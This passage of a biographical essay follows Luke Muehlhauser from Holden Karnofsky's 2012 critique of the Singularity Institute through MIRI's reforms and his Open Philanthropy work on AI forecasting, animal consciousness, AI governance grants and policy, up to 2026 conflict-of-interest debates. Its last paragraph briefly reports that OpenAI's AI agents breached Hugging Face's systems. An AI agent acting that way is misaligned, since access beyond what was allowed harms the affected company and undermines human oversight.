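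Some people replied to Karnofsky that a self-improving AI would inevitably become an agent. He answered that programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others expected people to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of Friendliness, and that the remedy was therefore to stop them from launching such machines.

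Before Karnofsky published, Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had not written a clear answer to Karnofsky's point about tools, though he thought the point was wrong. He defended the institute at length in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, and in the discussion he argued that the first objection depends on the second. That seems right, because if Friendliness theory reduces the danger of an agent only slightly, it is still worth having unless a safer alternative exists. Karnofsky did not accept the argument, and Muehlhauser thought they were talking past each other.

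Muehlhauser also said that tools would have safety problems. One likely problem is deciding what the tool should report to its user. A driver choosing a route knows to look at things like time and distance, but a plan to reorganise an economy would have millions of consequences, and the tool would have to pick out the few that people would object to. To do that well, it would need a good model of what people care about, and building one is close to the problem the institute wanted to solve. Karnofsky was right that people could first build powerful AI to answer questions. Companies did so, then adapted the same models to act as agents because agents were more useful.

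Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute was planning for one very specific future. Specialised AI might change the world so much that theories written in 2012 became useless. Programmers might also find that they could not separate making a system intelligent from making it helpful, since they judge programs like Siri by whether they help. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or meaningless, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet.

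Muehlhauser had partly anticipated this. In December he had said that the institute also studied strategies other than Friendly AI but had published little of that work. He had also named discoveries that would change its priorities, such as evidence that AI was far off and catastrophic bioterrorism was near. These statements address the charge of inflexibility better than they address Karnofsky's doubts about Friendliness theory, which remained the institute's main research programme.

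### Karnofsky on the organisation

Karnofsky was just as critical of the institute as an organisation. He thought it would have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued its enormous claims well. Its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific views, and he suspected they disagreed with those views. The institute had no clear measures of success, and its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI research. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed people at the institute before Muehlhauser arrived, one project they described was a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects like nutrition.

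He objected most of all to the common belief among the institute's staff and supporters that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays but did not think they proved this, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play. He wanted to see impressive achievements instead. He was also disturbed that someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, which was 22% of its $541,080 annual budget.

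He therefore advised donors to withhold their money, which he thought would help the institute's mission more than giving would. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, and suggested that donors committed to it put money aside until a better organisation appeared. He rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that the institute's leading figures rejected it too. But he did not want the institute to lose all its funding. He had a good impression of its new leaders, and said that Muehlhauser's willingness to admit the problems counted significantly in its favour.

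Muehlhauser accepted most of the criticism of the institute's past competence. He wrote that he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he arrived in April 2011, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". He said that since September the institute had gained a working donor database, monthly progress reports and staff work logs, and that three or four people now regularly checked its bank accounts. He dated the theft to 2010, a year later than Karnofsky did, and said the institute had won court judgments to recover much of the money. He claimed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of organisation.

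Yudkowsky replied that none of this could have happened without more funding than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that most of the changes had cost very little and that many came straight from a beginner's guide, *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. He said the institute had lacked "general rationality" rather than money. He himself read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the problem before, and did what they said. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

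This was a large concession to Karnofsky, and Muehlhauser went further. He wondered whether his colleagues were any more rational in general than someone who had kept a small business going for five years, or whether they were perhaps good at philosophy and poor at getting things done. One commenter was harsher, arguing that if the institute had ignored the basics of management, which anyone can look up, it might also be ignoring the basics of AI when it disagreed with experts in that field. Bad bookkeeping has little bearing on whether Good's argument is sound, but it is a reason not to take the staff's judgment on trust, and outsiders often had little else to rely on.

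Yudkowsky said he had already read the handbook in 2000, when he was founding the institute. Someone familiar with its earlier years recalled several attempts at a strategic plan, which took perhaps 400 to 1,800 hours in total and never produced a finished document. Yudkowsky also said he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He meant that donations had kept the institute alive, and able to take a chance on paying Muehlhauser, until it found someone who could run it. After they talked, Muehlhauser decided that some of Yudkowsky's apparent mistakes had been harder to foresee than he had thought. So the staff had known at least some of what to do, and Muehlhauser's main contribution was doing it.

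Muehlhauser had still not finished putting the institute's accounts in order by mid-2012. In a comment on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, a reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never donate to a charity without an outside audit. The strategic plan had promised audited accounts the previous August. Muehlhauser offered to ensure that donations given for an audit would be spent only on the audit and on a bookkeeper, who would first have to get the records into a state that an accountant would approve.

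### The institute by 2015

The institute soon changed more than it had planned to in 2011. Its plan from that year listed the Singularity Summit, an annual conference with about 1,000 attendees, as one of its four top priorities and an expected source of income. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The rationality training had moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, as planned.

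In 2013 Muehlhauser shifted MIRI from public outreach to mathematical research. It held workshops for mathematicians and computer scientists, and in 2014 it hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who then wrote a technical research agenda. The shift addressed Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's activities had little to do with its goals, but not his objections to the goals themselves, because MIRI was now concentrating on the kind of theory he expected to be irrelevant.

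The mathematical programme also relied on a guess about how people would build advanced AI. In the 2011 interview with MIRI, Muehlhauser said that a safe AI would probably have to choose its actions by an explicit decision theory that people could test mathematically, rather than by "relatively opaque" neural networks. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks. A theory of how an ideal agent would reason might still help people understand a messier one, but it is much harder to apply to these systems because nobody wrote down their decision procedures.

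Of the improvements at the institute, the administrative changes are the most likely to be due to Muehlhauser, because they were cheap and came within months of his arrival, after the institute had failed to make them for a decade. He shares the credit even for these, since Helm, hired the same day as Muehlhauser, built the donor database. Muehlhauser gave much of the credit for earlier reforms to a colleague, Amy Willey, who joined in December 2009 and had introduced monthly board meetings and financial reports before he came. MIRI would probably have done more mathematics under another director too, because Yudkowsky was already planning to return to AI research once he had finished his books on rationality.

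Muehlhauser deserves much less credit for the wider interest in AI risk at the end of his tenure. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a far larger audience than MIRI had reached. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, wrote in 2011 that Bostrom had found its work very helpful, but most of that work predated Muehlhauser's appointment. In January 2015, leading AI researchers discussed safety at a conference in Puerto Rico organised by another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research on the subject. MIRI was better placed to benefit from this attention than it would have been in 2011, because by the time Soares took over as executive director at the start of June 2015, it had a research agenda to show newly interested people.

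## Research and grantmaking after MIRI, 2015 to 2026

On May 6, 2015, Muehlhauser told MIRI's supporters in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he had taken a research position at GiveWell because of his "passion for doing research". He recalled reluctantly leaving his research post in 2011 and becoming executive director because he wanted to do what best served the mission. His explanation fits his next several years of work as a research analyst, though departing directors seldom air complaints in a farewell letter. He promised to keep supporting MIRI with money and advice, and mentioned this again in MIRI's *June 2015 Newsletter*.

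Muehlhauser and the rest of the board unanimously chose Nate Soares to replace him. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google. In a little over a year as a research fellow, he had written a dozen papers, half of them as main author. As in 2011, the board promoted a researcher who had joined recently, although Soares had at least co-founded "a startup or two" and managed two volunteer theatres. Soares wrote that MIRI had improved greatly under Muehlhauser, who had spent much of the past year tightening its daily operations with the management team.

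Muehlhauser's move to GiveWell was surprising, since its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had advised donors in 2012 not to fund the institute. Muehlhauser's announcement did not mention this advice and called GiveWell "an excellent cultural fit". Karnofsky described how his own views had changed in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic so important must have experts, and that they stayed silent because they had strong objections. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning, he began to suspect that most of them were simply uninterested. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky also saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools and agents that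 he had made himself.

By early 2015, Karnofsky thought the risk was real. He also said that MIRI had dealt with some of his organisational criticisms, especially its lack of focus. So Muehlhauser was joining someone who now agreed that the subject was important, and his own work as director had probably helped a little to bring that about.

### Past AI forecasts

Muehlhauser worked on the Open Philanthropy Project, which was then part of GiveWell and was deciding which causes to fund. People often dismissed forecasts of advanced AI by saying that the field had always promised too much. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated whether past mistakes should make us more sceptical of present forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, traced many famous predictions to their original sources, and tried to imagine how he would have judged them at the time.

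He found only one period of real hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973, and thought people had exaggerated how much hype there was even then. For example, Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also predicted that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made at least one error in the article, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

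I. J. Good's forecasts were among the worst. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. These errors don't undermine his argument, which is about what such a machine would do rather than when people will build one, but they are a reason to be wary of his confidence.

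The study also changed Muehlhauser's opinion of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser had expected little from someone who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but after reading the report he decided that Dreyfus had been largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly replied to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did. Karnofsky had noticed something similar about the response to MIRI, another outsider whose argument experts ignored without having a good answer to it. Muehlhauser admitted that in 1965 he might have ignored Dreyfus too.

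He also distrusted the data. Of the 65 published forecasts he examined, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had compiled the original collection, and he thought people with different social networks might have found quite different forecasts. He therefore advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the forecasts. His findings undermine the claim that AI researchers have always been overoptimistic, but they don't show that today's forecasts are accurate.

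In 2019 he returned to the problem and looked at forecasts on all subjects that reached at least ten years ahead. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) that one can learn little from past attempts. The forecasts were often too vague to judge right or wrong, forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence, and the facts needed to check the forecasts could be hard to find. This conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who, like Muehlhauser, chose a career because of a forecast about the coming century.

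### Which animals are conscious?

Open Philanthropy also considered grants to improve the lives of chickens and fish, so it needed some idea of which animals' lives matter morally. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* investigated which beings deserve moral concern for their own sake. He considered only one criterion, whether a being has subjective experiences, and put off the question of how much each being should count.

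No existing theory of consciousness satisfied Muehlhauser. He also doubted that sophisticated behaviour proves that an animal is conscious, and explained why with a thought experiment. In it, people are conscious only because one part of the brain sends information to a second part in its natural form. Someone's brain is then rewired so that the first part encrypts the information, the second processes it without decrypting it (which is mathematically possible), and a third decrypts the result. That person would behave exactly as before, and would even claim to be conscious, but would not be. Muehlhauser used the example to illustrate how different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, and didn't think that any brain works like this. Someone who thinks that consciousness is only a matter of behaving in the right way would reject the example, since it assumes that the internal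 process matters.

He began with intuitive guesses about each species and identified four factors influencing them: how recently the species shared an ancestor with humans, how similar its brain is to ours, how sophisticated its behaviour seems, and how many neurons it has. He then adjusted some of the guesses. The second column of figures below is usually higher because he suspected he would care about a slightly broader range of experiences than the human-like ones he used to define consciousness.

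| | Probability of consciousness | Probability of consciousness he would care about morally |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in 2016 | under 5% | under 5% |

Muehlhauser called these probabilities "made-up" and said he had little reason to think he was good at estimating them. He published them so that other people could disagree with him more precisely. He expected specialists to find most of the figures for animals too low, partly because people who doubt that animals are conscious are unlikely to spend their careers studying the subject. Similarly, the people who have studied AI risk the longest are mostly those who already took it seriously.

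The question he postponed is probably more important for choosing grants. In the second column, chimpanzees are only four and a half times as likely as crabs to have experiences that matter, whereas he suspected that the moral weight of conscious animals could vary by several orders of magnitude. Still, when a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy had changed any grant recommendations because of the report, Muehlhauser (2017) replied, "We have!" in *Hi, I’m Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy’s new report on consciousness*.

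### Funding AI governance

By the winter of 2020 to 2021, Muehlhauser was writing on behalf of the AI governance programme. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* begins with an example of what a funder might achieve. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced a bill to help former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting disarmament programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

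Open Philanthropy wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This idea is broader than the one that had persuaded Muehlhauser in 2010, because software could be transformative without being superintelligent or designing its own successors. The case for these grants therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He mentioned that quite limited AI might contribute to an accidental nuclear war if the United States and Russia used it to automate parts of their command systems.

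Muehlhauser thought the main difficulty was that nobody knew which policies would help. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the direction of the effect is unclear. Such uncertainty can make a grant much less attractive. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 15% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 25 units, and each one costs $40,000.

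For this reason, Open Philanthropy put much of the money into research and training, which could help people work out what to do. One of its main grantees was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $2,537,600 over two years to do research and train people who wanted to enter the field. Muehlhauser's programme also funded scholarships, careers advice and work on verifying that AI systems are reliable. It supported the Wilson Center, which held seminars on AI for members of Congress and their staff. Grantees did not have to share his interest in transformative AI as long as he thought their work would help.

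### His 2023 policy ideas

In April 2023, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). He stressed that the opinions were his own, that none of the ideas was original to him, and that experts disagreed about all of them. Several of the proposals work only in combination. He wanted the government to track the most advanced chips and require a licence to assemble large numbers of them, because otherwise a developer could train a dangerous model on hardware that nobody knew about. Developers would also need a licence for the most capable models, which would make it easier to impose security requirements and independent safety tests. He also proposed export controls on the models, mandatory accident reporting, clearer liability for harm, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

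The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) and strongly opposed the second idea, requiring security features on advanced chips. He thought it amounted to "a complete surveillance society" for computers and would drive activity underground. Muehlhauser had limited the proposal to cutting-edge chips, so it would not have covered most home computers. But he wanted the features to let someone monitor the chips and perhaps turn them off remotely, and a government could abuse those powers. Cowen also complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list. Muehlhauser's stated justification was a survey in which half of the experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey is evidence that experts are worried, but it does not model how the disaster would happen.

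The post is also the clearest statement of how his view of the risk had developed since he left MIRI. He still considered existential risk from AI "plausible and urgent", but was less sure than the writer of a recent *Time* op-ed about how likely it was, what form it might take and whether anyone could reduce it. The writer was presumably Yudkowsky, who had just called in the magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon had argued for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. By the winter of 2020 to 2021 he expected some advanced and potentially dangerous capabilities "in the coming decades".

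In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky alleged that Open Philanthropy had been far too complacent during these years. He said it had underestimated how soon superhuman AI would arrive and how likely it was to be disastrous, and that these mistakes had controlled its funding. One person replied that at a private talk in 2018, people close to the funder had wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. If so, Open Philanthropy's public statements may be a poor guide to what its staff and advisers believed.

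Muehlhauser did not mention his 2011 conclusion that technology would swamp purely social factors in either of his posts on governance, but in both he assumed that laws could make a difference. In the Nunn–Lugar example, a law and some money determined what happened to thousands of existing weapons. In 2023 he wrote that being able to slow AI down during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it immediately.

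### Anthropic and his present role

When he published the 12 ideas, Muehlhauser was on the board of the AI company Anthropic. He disclosed this in a footnote and said he owned no shares and received no pay. The company still had an interest in his proposals. Licences would have burdened it, but might also have kept out smaller competitors, and he wanted to relax antitrust rules so that leading developers could collaborate on safety. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that he was stepping down to focus on Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thanked him for helping the company grow "in line with our public benefit mission".

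In July 2026 his job at the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, became narrower. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, who had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would take over US AI policy. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney for this purpose, and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". Coefficient Giving lists him as the team's managing director. His team may still make some American grants during the transition. In 2023 he had written that he knew much less about politics outside the United States and had not yet seen a proposal for a global agreement that was likely to be both feasible and effective. He thought then that the United States should act first and persuade other countries to follow.

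Critics say that people like Muehlhauser are too close to the companies they want to regulate. They usually make this criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and has long had ties to Coefficient Giving. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Some of the ties are personal. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky*.

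Money may be a bigger problem. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic went public on November 19, and Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that this had made many effective altruists on its staff extremely rich. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also had a lot of money invested in AI. If these accounts are right, a law that slowed the leading AI companies could shrink the budget of the people advocating it. That is a serious conflict of interest, even if nobody has shown that it has altered any of Muehlhauser's grants.

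The Trump administration has attacked effective altruists for nearly the opposite reason, accusing them of promoting AI "doom". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports the reply that these attacks distract from growing public concern about AI. That reply does not answer Williams, because a funder can be alarmed by AI and still depend on it for money.

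A better reply is that Coefficient Giving pays for scrutiny of AI companies. According to Stan, it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood's work is good evidence that the funder will support critical examination of the industry, but weaker evidence that it is independent of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and has much closer ties to Coefficient Giving.
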